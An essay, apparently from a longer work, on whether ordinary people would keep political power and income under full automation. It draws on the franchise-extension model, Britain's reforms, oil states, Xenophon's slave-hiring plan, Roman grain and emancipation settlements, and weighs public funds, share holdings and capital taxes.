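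Slave societies depended on free people who could fight. Athenian warships needed about 170 rowers each, many of them poor citizens. An anonymous Athenian writer of the fifth century BCE, who disliked democracy, admitted that the poor deserved their share of public offices because they rowed the ships that made the city powerful.

Rome's army also depended on free recruits. Appian writes that Tiberius Gracchus defended his land reform by complaining that enslaved people were useless in war while the free Italians who supplied soldiers were sinking into poverty. A group of senators and their followers killed him the same year, although his land commission continued its work. Rome's need for soldiers gave its rulers a reason to share land, but many of them still refused.

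People can lose a privileged position quickly once nobody needs what they do. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose skill with the sword was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. In 1876 the Japanese government replaced the samurai's hereditary payments with bonds. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them.

### Why a ruling class would give away votes

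An elite often cannot prevent a revolt by handing out money while keeping its power, as Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* People who could revolt today may be unable to next year, and they know that the payments would then stop. Giving them the franchise, or right to vote, makes the elite's promise to keep sharing hard to break.

In the model, a rich elite holds power over a poor majority. At the start of each year, everyone learns whether the poor are organised enough to revolt, which they are with probability q. The elite then either gives everyone the vote or sets the tax rate itself, and the poor decide whether to revolt. If the poor have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone.

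Suppose 80 poor people earn 5 a year each and 20 rich people earn 30 each, so total income is 1,000. Taxes have a ceiling because above some rate the rich would move their capital into activities the state cannot tax. If the ceiling is 40 percent, the state can collect 400 and pay everybody 4. Each poor person then has 7 and each rich person has 22. A revolt always succeeds in the model but destroys part of the economy. If half survives, the 80 poor people share 500 a year, or 6.25 each, and the rich have nothing.

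If the elite shares nothing, the poor revolt, because 6.25 is more than 5. If the poor have the vote, they get 7 every year and stay peaceful. The elite would prefer to pay only in years when a revolt is possible. Such payments raise a poor person's income from 5 to 7 in a dangerous year and leave it at 5 in a calm one. If people give each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before, the payments are worth as much as this steady income:

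7 − 1.8 × (1 − q)

The 1.8 is the 2 that a poor person misses out on in a calm year, multiplied by 0.9 because the calm years are in the future.

| Chance that a revolt is possible in any later year | Emergency payments are worth | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.56 | Gives the vote |
| 50% | 6.10 | Gives the vote |
| 60% | 6.28 | Makes payments and keeps power |
| 80% | 6.64 | Makes payments and keeps power |

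The elite can keep power only if the payments are worth at least the 6.25 that a revolt would bring, which requires a chance of about 58 percent or more that workers can enforce them. Surprisingly, the model therefore implies that a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote, because it can always enforce the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe. Its rulers created a welfare state in the nineteenth century but kept real power until 1919. South Korea and Taiwan followed a similar path after 1949. Frightened by the communist victory in China, South Korea's government redistributed 50 percent of farmland and Taiwan's about 25 percent. Neither country became a democracy until much later.

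The model assumes nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed political parties.

### Britain from 1832 to 1884

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The prime minister who introduced the first reform, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had been frequent for twenty years. The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000 in a population of nearly 24 million. In 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park and during an economic slump, Parliament increased it from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, which gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. The 1884 act doubled the electorate.

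Large-scale sharing followed slowly. In 1870 Parliament committed the government to providing schools for all, and the proportion of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 percent that year to 100 percent in 1900. Between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions, minimum wages, and health and unemployment insurance. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

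The model fits Britain's later voting reforms better than the first. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to only some people is not a credible promise to share wealth unless it makes the poor the majority of voters, and the first reform, in 1832, did not do that.

There is good evidence that violence helped the 1832 act to pass. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Swing riots, an uprising of farm labourers that peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. They counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung more towards candidates who supported reform. By the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. Because the riots had spread along the roads from a village in Kent, Aidt and Franck also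 used travel time from that village to separate the effect of the riots from other local differences. This method gave larger estimates, which suggest the riots could explain the whole gain.

But fear was not the only reason. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines the vote of 22 March 1831, when the reform bill survived in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members of Parliament more than violent unrest did, and rural riots had no clear effect on them. Some members also supported reform because their area would gain seats. The two results are compatible, since most members did not live in the places that elected them, while the voters had seen the riots themselves.

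Other historians and economists put more weight on rivalry within the elite. Some argue that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli supported the 1867 reform to win new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strong, and that he lost the next election. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would lead politicians to spend less on favours for particular groups and more on public goods.

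If elites shared mainly because they feared revolt, people will lose influence when a revolt can no longer succeed. Some of that influence could survive automation if petitions, party rivalry and the elite's own wish for better government were also major reasons for sharing.

### What automation would take away

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, points out that states have existed for about 5,000 years but democracy has been common for only about 200 of them. Garfinkel thinks industry made democracy easier for elites to accept. Voters are less likely to break up a car factory than a landed estate, and a factory owner can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from taxpayer-funded schools. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers could gather in cities and because states needed mass armies.

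Full automation would reverse most of these changes. Strikes would have no effect, governments would not need conscripts, and machines might suppress protests better than police officers can. Owners would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare could vote to take their wealth without disrupting production. Garfinkel therefore expects democracy to decline over the coming centuries, but accepts that theories of why it spread are very hard to confirm.

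In the franchise example, how much the rich share depends heavily on whether a revolt could still succeed. Suppose machines take over all the work, so the 80 poor people earn nothing and the 20 rich people receive the whole 1,000. If half the economy would survive a revolt, even giving the poor the vote would not prevent one, because a 40 percent tax gives each poor person only 4 and a revolt gives them 6.25. If robotic police made a revolt so destructive that only 5 percent of the economy would survive, it would bring each poor person about 0.63 a year. If a revolt were possible every year, the rich could prevent it by giving the poor around 50 of their 1,000. If revolt became impossible, they would not need to give anything. In this model, people receive what they could take by force, regardless of how much they need to live on.

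Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a similar outcome as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. He argues that once owners no longer need workers, they have no incentive to support a basic income, public schools or health care. He adds that people who hope for a leisured "digital Athens" simply assume that democracy will survive.

Carvalho also explains how owners could withdraw from society. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and spends the profits, and the state taxes the profits, the wages and the family's purchases. If the family switched the factory to making robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, the state would have no sales or wages to tax. He notes that even a feudal lord lived among the people who ran his estate and owed them customary duties.

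For this reason Carvalho prefers a different precedent, the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. The parallel with full automation is closest where settlers wanted only the land and drove people off it, much as Highland landlords cleared their tenants. It is much weaker where colonisers wanted mines and plantations, because they needed workers and forced people to work. But indigenous peoples had no say in the colonial state, whereas people in today's democracies would enter an automated economy with the vote.

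### Governments that live on oil

No country has yet run without workers, but some governments have lived for decades on oil income, which requires very few of them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare these states with a future AI economy. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. When AI supplies the income, organisations lose the first reason. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than their wealth would suggest.

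One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide a similar share of a government's revenue, that government would depend much less on its citizens' work.

Oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a different autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controls the money, the comparable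 fall was from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers shared wealth where they faced credible threats of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. This fits the franchise model well, because the rulers provided welfare and kept their power. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an AI state. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and with AI surveillance and cheap drones he might have little to fear.

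Economists and political scientists have long disputed whether oil makes countries less democratic. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but they also differ from democracies in their history, religion and neighbours. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2007) therefore followed each country over time, and found no link between dependence on resources and the decline of democracy or the survival of dictatorships.

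Andersen and Ross (*The big oil change*, 2014) re-examined the data, which go back to 1800. They accept that there may have been no oil curse before the 1970s, but find a strong one from about 1980. They attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that had gone to Western companies. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion with a better method for handling gaps in the data.

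More recently, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them were more democratic than before. A worldwide trend could explain part of this, but fifteen years after the peak, these countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points more than the trend, and those of the larger producers by about 20 points more.

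The cause of the oil curse is still disputed. The curse grew stronger in the 1990s, when oil income per person was at its lowest since the 1950s, and Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) looks for the explanation in Cold War politics. If outside support for dictators was a large part of the cause, oil income alone would be a weaker guide to the effects of AI wealth.

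Norway is probably the most hopeful example for AI states. Its oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies did not. A reader's comment on the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway differs from a country like Congo in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything about institutions. That is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but the research on many countries also suggests that institutions matter.

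AI could be more or less likely than oil to cause a resource curse. Oil states still need officials, soldiers and engineers, and their leaders know that the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to educate people. Drago and Laine expect neither limit to apply to AI. But private companies own most AI systems, and Andersen and Ross found a curse only after governments took control of the oil income. A government that taxes AI companies would presumably have to bargain with their owners, and Carvalho expects this to give the AI industry a say in what the government pays for.

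### Support for people who do not work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, which suggests that governments do not care only about useful workers. They see no law of nature that would prevent these payments from continuing.

Trammell and Ho explain continued redistribution as an arrangement among taxpayers. Each rich person pays his taxes because the others' taxes fund the courts that would make him pay if he refused. This arrangement can last even if the people who receive the money have no power. Trammell and Ho admit, however, that a shock could lead the rich to renegotiate it.

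Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem that the powerful will support people whose labour they don't need. Retired people have usually paid taxes for decades, today's workers expect to be old themselves, and the elderly can vote. In Britain, state pensions came only after most working men had the vote. Payments to people born with disabilities that prevent them from ever working are better evidence, because these recipients never had any labour to withdraw. But they are a small minority, and supporting them costs far less than supporting nearly everyone would.

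Growth could make it cheaper to replace the earnings that poor people lose. In the franchise example, paying the 80 poor people what they used to earn would take 400 of the original 1,000, or 40 percent of total income. If automation raised total income to 10,000, it would take only 4 percent. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that growth, together with the ability of democratic governments to respond, may offset much of the harm that AI could do to democracy in rich countries. But a ruler who can easily afford to share may still refuse, as Equatorial Guinea shows. Either the government must already want to spend the money, or voters must be able to force it to.

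Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks AI would have done limited damage in the United States of the 1950s, when taxes were strongly progressive and regulation was strict, but will do more today because billionaires already have great political influence.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power even if production doesn't need them, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. Many people may have that ability even if few own the machines, and AI could increase it, for example by making biological weapons easier to develop. Trammell and Patel don't want anyone to threaten the rich with a virus, but they think societies could design a safer form of the same leverage. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and now get by going to the gym.

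Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment, with a device for shutting it down or even destroying it. People could then switch off machines the way workers once withdrew their labour. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be very dangerous, and offer the idea mainly to show how directly people could control capital.

An off switch would work like a strike only if people were willing to use it. Suppose a million citizens each own a machine that earns 50 a day. If they all switch off their machines for ten days, the economy loses 500 million and each citizen gives up 500. That might be a credible threat to a company that needs the machines, but a much weaker one to a government that could take over the equipment and disable the switches. So the switches would need legal protection, which people would have to win while they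 still had the power to demand it. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to watch its citizens more closely.

### Taxing owners when nobody has to work

Taxing the rich may also become easier in some ways. Governments now limit taxes on high earnings partly to preserve the incentive to work hard and start businesses. Trammell and Patel argue that this reason disappears when machines do the work. They also think voters will find it fairer to tax capital income, especially from inherited wealth, than wages. They add that this depends on democracy lasting.

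Owners could respond to higher taxes by moving their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the earnings. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100 percent return, which very fast automated growth might bring, this takes about seven months. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need skilled workers nearby. Machines that wear out quickly would make moving easier still.

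Owners cannot move land to escape a tax, but land and other natural resources earn too little of the world's income for a tax on them alone to prevent extreme inequality. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a common tax on capital, which they think would become harder. Today a tax haven has a small economy because it has few people, so larger countries can punish it with little harm to themselves. In an automated economy, a small country that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries that object to its low taxes and perhaps threaten them.

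### Robotic police and armies

The franchise model's assumption that nobody can take back the vote has been wrong before. After the revolution of 1848, France gave all men the vote. In 1850 its parliament took the vote away from 2.8 million of them, and the following year Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup, for which he needed soldiers who would obey him. In Germany in 1918, by contrast, army units revolted and the old elite accepted democracy to avoid a revolution.

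A robotic army would remove the risk of soldiers refusing orders. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling group with such an army could suppress revolts without any popular support, which is the most serious threat to their argument. Surveillance can also help rulers suppress revolts, and much sooner than robotic armies could. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped prevent more of it. The research also found that China has exported such systems to many other countries, particularly autocracies and weak democracies.

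How much power people kept would depend on which jobs machines took over first. If robots replaced the police while factories and hospitals still needed people, a government could clear protesters from the streets but could not end a general strike. If AI did most civilian work while armies were still made up of people, workers could no longer gain much by striking, but a government that wanted to cancel elections would still need soldiers, who might side with their families. People would lose both protections only when machines did both kinds of work.

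A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve any use of robotic forces inside the country, so that no leader could command them alone. This rule would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they disobey orders. It would have to be in force, and hard to change, before a government had robots it could use to overrule the legislature.

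## Past attempts to share the income from property and unfree labour

Citizens who still have political power can use it to acquire productive property in common, instead of relying on payments that its owners might stop. One of the oldest surviving plans for this is Xenophon's *Ways and Means*, from about 355 BC, when Athens had just lost a war against its own allies. Some politicians argued that the poverty of ordinary Athenians forced the city to treat other Greeks unjustly. Xenophon, an Athenian soldier and historian, looked for a way to support the citizens from the city's own territory. He proposed that the city buy enslaved people until it held three for every citizen, and hire them out to the operators of its silver mines.

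### Three enslaved workers for every citizen

Rich Athenians already made money by hiring out enslaved people. In the fifth century BC, the general Nicias hired out a thousand mine workers to a Thracian named Sosias, who paid him an obol a day for each and had to keep up their number. Powell (2015) notes in *Xenophon's Poroi* that this last condition covered workers who were injured, fell sick or died. Xenophon proposed that the city collect the same fee and share it among its citizens. Three obols, or half a drachma, would feed a citizen for a day.

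An obol a day comes to 60 drachmas over a 360-day year, so 6,000 enslaved people would bring in 60 talents a year, at 6,000 drachmas to the talent. Xenophon thought the city could start with 1,200 people and use the income from their work to reach 6,000 within five or six years. That fivefold increase takes growth of 38 percent a year over five years, or 31 percent over six. If Athens reinvested everything and each person brought in 60 drachmas a year, the price of a person must have been between 158 and 195 drachmas, so a year's income from about three people would buy one more.

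That is a return of about 33 percent a year, compared with 6 to 10 percent in most estimates for the American South. The Athenian income also had no end date, because the hirer replaced any enslaved person who died. The return was probably high because the investment was risky. Many enslaved people had escaped after 413 BC, when the Spartans occupied Decelea, near Athens, and work in the mines had dwindled.

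Xenophon's plan would have reduced its own return. The city would have driven up the price of enslaved people by bidding for tens of thousands of them, and hirers would have paid less once labour became plentiful. Xenophon saw the first problem and advised the city to buy gradually. He answered the second only by insisting that the mines could absorb any number of workers, which is the weakest claim in the plan.

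For about 30,000 citizens, the full scheme needed 90,000 enslaved people, who would have earned the city 900 talents a year. That is about seven times the city's revenue in 355 BC, which Sancho Rocher (2024), in *Jenofonte, Póroi*, puts at 130 talents. Estimates of how many people worked in the mines in ancient times are far lower, usually between about 10,000 and 36,000.

The time needed to reach 90,000 enslaved people depends on how much of the income Athens spends on its citizens along the way. Xenophon suggested that once the city had 6,000, it could spend 20 of the 60 talents they brought in on buying more and keep 40 for other purposes. The table assumes a constant price of 180 drachmas per person.

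| What Athens does with the income | Years to get from 6,000 to 90,000 people | Left for citizens in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests all of it | about 9 | nothing |
| Reinvests a third of it every year | about 26 | 40 talents |
| Reinvests a fixed 20 talents a year | about 126 | 40 talents |

Powell uses the slowest reading of the plan and concludes that it would have taken more than 125 further years. In the meantime, with 10,000 people in the mines and 20 talents set aside, each citizen would have received about 16 drachmas a year instead of the 180 that three obols a day add up to.

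Xenophon wanted citizens to contribute to the first purchases of enslaved people according to their means, but he promised every citizen the same three obols a day. Someone who contributed 1,000 drachmas would earn 18 percent a year, while someone who contributed 100 would earn 180 percent. In effect, this was a progressive tax with an equal dividend. At first, though, the plan could not have paid everyone, because hiring out 1,200 people would have covered three obols a day for only 400 citizens.

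Xenophon also wanted to share the risk of looking for new silver. A man who dug in a new place got rich if he found good ore but lost his money if he did not, so few people tried. Xenophon proposed that the ten tribes of citizens each receive the same number of enslaved workers, dig separately and pool whatever they found. If one in five new diggings found silver, a lone digger would fail 80 percent of the time, but all ten tribes would fail only about 11 percent of the time.

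Under Xenophon's plan, only citizens would have received the benefits. The city would have branded the people it bought and put them in the navy or infantry in wartime. Some scholars think he intended them to live fairly independently, with some hope of freedom. Powell disagrees because mining was brutal work and the plan depended on hiring out thousands of people.

### Why Athens did not do it

There is no sign that Athens ever carried out Xenophon's plan, and nobody knows exactly why. Buying the first 1,200 people would have cost 36 to 40 talents, more than a quarter of the city's yearly revenue. Xenophon conceded that war taxes might have left citizens unable to contribute, and suggested using the extra revenue that peace would bring. The Greek historian Andreas Andreades thought the Athenians were too humane to exploit people on this scale. Powell finds no evidence for that and blames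 caution, a lack of collective will and more urgent business.

Athens also turned out not to need the plan. Private investors returned to the mines within about ten years, and the city's revenue rose to 400 talents by around 342 BC. The city seems to have received much of the benefit through leases and taxes, without buying slaves.

Many modern scholars have judged Xenophon's proposal harshly. Powell's survey of their verdicts includes "naive" and "fantastic", and Andreades called the daily payment a form of graft. Others have argued about its political purpose. Philippe Gauthier believed the payment would give poor citizens time to take part in politics, while Eckart Schütrumpf believed it would replace the fees for attending the assembly and the courts, so that the poor would stop coming. Sancho Rocher points out that Xenophon never proposes to weaken popular participation. A citizen who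 attended all forty assemblies in a year earned only 45 drachmas, while three obols a day would have come to four times as much over the year.

More recent work takes the economics seriously. In a 2019 commentary, David Whitehead rejects the charge that Xenophon was economically illiterate, and Trevett's review of it, *Xénophon. Poroi* (2020), calls this correction "important and salutary". Powell shows that Xenophon thought carefully about what would frighten off investors. Both points about his understanding of business are fair, but the arithmetic of the full scheme is still hard to defend, because it depends on the price of enslaved people and the fee for their work staying the same while the number of workers grows many times over.

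### Grain instead of ownership

Rome shared the income of its empire on a much larger scale, but as food. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus had a law passed that let citizens in the city buy grain at a low fixed price. From 58 BC the grain was free. The usual ration was five modii a month, or about 33 kilograms of wheat, which was more than one man could eat and too little for a family of four.

In 62 BC, Cato persuaded the Roman senate to include the landless poor in the grain distribution, to stop them from supporting Julius Caesar. Plutarch, in *Cato the Younger*, puts the cost from then on at 1,250 talents a year. If about 300,000 men received the grain, this comes to 25 denarii each, between a fifth and a quarter of a legionary's yearly pay. *Feeding the City*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, estimates that under Augustus the recipients and their families numbered 520,000, in a city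 of 790,000 to 1,090,000 people.

The recipients of Rome's grain dole had no claim on the farms in Sicily, Africa and later Egypt that grew most of the grain. They received a share only if their names were on an official list. In 46 BC Caesar cut the list from 320,000 names to 150,000, and the men he removed were left with no property from the scheme. Still, emperors went on distributing food in Rome for centuries, far longer than most schemes for dividing up land have lasted.

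Tiberius Gracchus had tried to give people ownership of land. His commission handed out public plots that recipients were barred by law from selling, presumably because he expected the rich to buy them back. Within a few years of his brother Gaius's death in 121 BC, another law removed the ban. According to Appian, the rich began buying up the plots at once, and some drove the owners out on various pretexts. The ban had protected the poor as a group, but it had also prevented families with bad plots from selling them and starting again elsewhere.

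### Who held the property after emancipation

When governments ended slavery and serfdom, they had to decide who would bear the loss and who would keep the land. In 1833 Britain passed an act that ended slavery in most of its empire and granted slaveholders 20 million pounds, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, for some 800,000 enslaved people. That was 25 pounds for each person freed, close to a year's pay for an English farm labourer and a little under half of the person's estimated market value. The freed people received nothing, and most had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for much of the week, as so-called apprentices, until 1838.

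Those extra years were worth a lot to the owners. In the earlier example of a worker who yields 100 dollars a year for twenty years, the first four years account for 37 percent of the price. An owner who received nearly half the price in cash and most of four more years' work therefore lost much less than one might assume from the act. The government borrowed most of the money, and British taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015.

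Russia's emancipation of 1861 freed about 23 million serfs of private landlords and let most of them acquire land, but the peasants had to pay for it. Officials set the price at the sum that would earn a peasant's old yearly dues at 6 percent interest, so dues of 9 roubles meant a price of 150 roubles. For a full-sized plot, the state advanced the landlord 80 percent of this, or 120 roubles. The peasant then repaid the state 7.20 roubles a year for 49 years, about 353 roubles in all.

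The dues had reflected the lord's power over his serfs as well as the value of the land, so the price made peasants pay for part of their own freedom. By one well-known estimate, the price was 867 million roubles for land with a market value of about 650 million. The government cancelled the remaining payments from 1907, after the revolution of 1905.

The United States compensated slave owners only in the District of Columbia, where Congress in 1862 allowed up to 300 dollars for each person freed. It gave freed people almost no land. In January 1865 General William Sherman reserved a strip of the coast from South Carolina to Florida for freed families, in plots of up to 40 acres. Around 40,000 people settled on some 400,000 acres, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of the land to its former owners.

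If the four million freed people made up 800,000 families, giving each family forty acres would have taken about 32 million acres. In 1866 Congress opened 46 million acres of public land in five Southern states to settlers. But much of it was swamp or pine forest, and few freed people had the money for tools or for food to last until the first harvest.

Freed people gained a great deal from freedom even without property, because they could keep their earnings and choose their work. Under full automation, people's labour would earn little or nothing, so the right to sell it would not help them. Their incomes would then depend almost entirely on the distribution of property, which governments settled in the owners' favour in the nineteenth century.

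### How much control citizens would have

Trammell and Ho compare modern proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself. The table also shows which historical case each proposal most resembles.

| Proposal | What a citizen gets | Citizen's control over the capital | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | A regular payment out of taxes | Only through elections | Xenophon's three obols, without the property behind them |
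| Public services | Free food, housing, transport and so on | Not ranked by Trammell and Ho | Roman grain |
| State fund | A share of what the fund earns | The state votes as a shareholder | Xenophon's full plan |
| Individual holdings | Shares in the citizen's own name | The citizen votes and collects dividends | Land for Roman citizens or freed families |

A government that pays a cash income has to tax companies that do business in its territory. A state fund that owns shares in a company keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad. Having citizens own shares individually adds another safeguard, because the dividends reach them without passing through the government.

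The ranking has exceptions. A democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively could have more influence over a company than millions of small shareholders who never vote. Individual holdings could also consist of non-voting shares. State funds also differ in how they use their money. Alaska's pays residents a cash dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

Citizens could also buy shares with a cash income, so it is not obvious that the state should do it for them. Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the one between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps. They offer three reasons why the state might hand over capital:

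- Some people would save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to living on wages.
- Widely held capital protects everybody from the political influence of a few rich owners, a benefit that an individual buyer has little reason to pay for.
- One large investor can do some things more cheaply than millions of small ones, such as investing in private companies.

Russia's voucher scheme shows how much the rules on selling matter. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast, and many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply. Managers and a small number of investors soon controlled many of the best companies. A ban on selling could have prevented some of this, but it would not have helped a family that needed food that month. A cash income alongside the shares would reduce the pressure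 to sell.

### Workers as owners of the machines

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued for a narrower kind of ownership in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015). Like Wiener, he said that a machine's cost limits the wage of anyone whose job it can do, and he concluded that workers should own part of the capital that replaces them. He favoured employee share ownership and profit sharing, which many companies already offer. About 15 million people in the United States belong to employee share ownership plans.

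Owning shares in their company would make up for only part of the wages workers lose to machines. Suppose a company pays 1,000 workers 50,000 dollars a year each, 50 million in all, and saves 20 million a year by replacing them with machines that cost 30 million. If the workers own 30 percent of the company, their share of the saving is 6,000 dollars each. Even if they owned all of it, they would get only 20,000 dollars each, less than half their old wages. If rivals buy the same machines, competition will lower prices, so most of the saving will go to customers and the workers will get even less.

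Employee ownership also ties people's savings to the company that employs them, so workers can lose their jobs and savings at once. It gives nothing to people who have no job when the machines are introduced. AI companies have few employees for their size, so shares for their staff would make several thousand people rich and leave out nearly everybody else. These problems are smaller if workers own a little of many companies, but Freeman's proposal then becomes much like individual holdings for all citizens.

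### What a dividend of 20,000 dollars would take

A fund that paid everybody in a country 20,000 dollars a year out of its income from capital would need 400,000 dollars per person at a return of 5 percent. For the 340 million people in the United States, that is 136 trillion dollars. The Federal Reserve put the net worth of American households and non-profit organisations at roughly 180 trillion in late 2025, so the fund would need about three quarters of it. The richest 1 percent hold a little under a third of that wealth, so taking all their property would provide less than half of the fund.

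| Yearly return | Capital per person | Capital for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $667,000 | $227 trillion |
| 5% | $400,000 | $136 trillion |
| 10% | $200,000 | $68 trillion |
| 20% | $100,000 | $34 trillion |

A fund that pays out its whole 5 percent return never grows, so its dividend would fall further behind the average income every year. If it reinvested 2 percent to grow with the economy, it could pay out only 3 percent and would need 227 trillion dollars, more than the country's total household wealth.

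The yearly payments would total 6.8 trillion dollars, about as much as the federal government spends. A government could raise that sum by taxing incomes, without owning anything, but people would then depend on each new legislature to keep collecting the tax that funds their cash income. Norway's oil fund has come closest to the full amount of capital per person, but a country of five and a half million people needed about thirty years of selling oil and gas to the rest of Europe to build it.

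Very productive machines would make the task easier, as the last two rows show, but mainly for a fund that already held its shares or could build new machines at cost. Share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits, so a government that waited until AI was clearly profitable before buying shares on the stock market would pay today's shareholders for most of the future gains. Taxpayers similarly bought out slave owners in the British settlement of 1833.

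For this reason, some proposals current in 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies in particular. Trammell and Ho list such shares as one form of individual holdings. An early stake would be cheap compared with what it might later be worth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a broader version in 2021, in which every large company would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of its market value in its own shares. His plan would have distributed cash and shares to citizens every year. If a public fund instead kept all the shares and reinvested the dividends, it would own half of each company after about 27 years.

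A stake in Anthropic and OpenAI, which both lost money in the third quarter of 2026, would pay very little now. Their entire revenue for that quarter would have come to about 80 dollars per American. For a 20 percent public stake to pay every American 20,000 dollars a year at a 5 percent return, the companies would have to be worth 680 trillion dollars, nearly four times all of today's household wealth.

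But a stake in AI companies can still work as insurance. If AI turns out to be less useful than its makers expect, the shares will pay little, but most people will still have their wages. The shares would become very valuable if AI companies came to earn most of the income that now goes to workers, which is when people would need the money. The insurance fails if the profits go to chip makers or the owners of power stations instead. A fund that held shares in all of these businesses would be safer because it would spread the risk, which is also why Xenophon wanted the tribes to pool their finds.

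### Taxing capital

Unless governments confiscate shares or companies give them away, someone has to pay for the public's capital. Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on capital that rise steeply with wealth. A tax on the spending of the rich would also raise money, but the rich might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and the same few people would still own the machines.

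Trammell and Patel admit that taxing capital would do more economic damage than it does today. When machines build more machines, saving raises the growth rate, so anything that discourages saving slows growth. Economists would usually prefer a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared out equally, because it doesn't penalise saving. Trammell and Patel accept the efficiency argument, but argue that ownership would still become completely concentrated because large investors earn higher returns.

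How much a tax on capital reduces its growth depends partly on how the revenue is used. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, its owners reinvest everything, and the state takes 5 percent of their holdings each year. If people spend the proceeds, the country ends up with much less capital. If a public fund reinvests them, total capital grows almost as before, and the public owns half of it after about 14 years, but citizens receive nothing during that time. Athens would have faced the same choice between paying citizens three obols sooner and buying more enslaved workers.

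Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. They cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. At a 5 percent return, a grant of 166,000 dollars at birth grows to 400,000 by age 18. Giving one to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost about 600 billion dollars a year, a third of 1 percent of household wealth. But the grants would take a lifetime to reach everybody, and workers already replaced by machines would get nothing.

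They also suggest ways to slow the concentration of wealth without taking any of it. A government could make it easier for small savers to pool their money, or push fast-growing private companies to sell shares to the public. It could require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of foundations. It might also have to limit how fast poor people could spend their capital, since a family that ran out could not earn it back. Like the protection Tiberius Gracchus wanted for his smallholders, this limit would reduce people's freedom.

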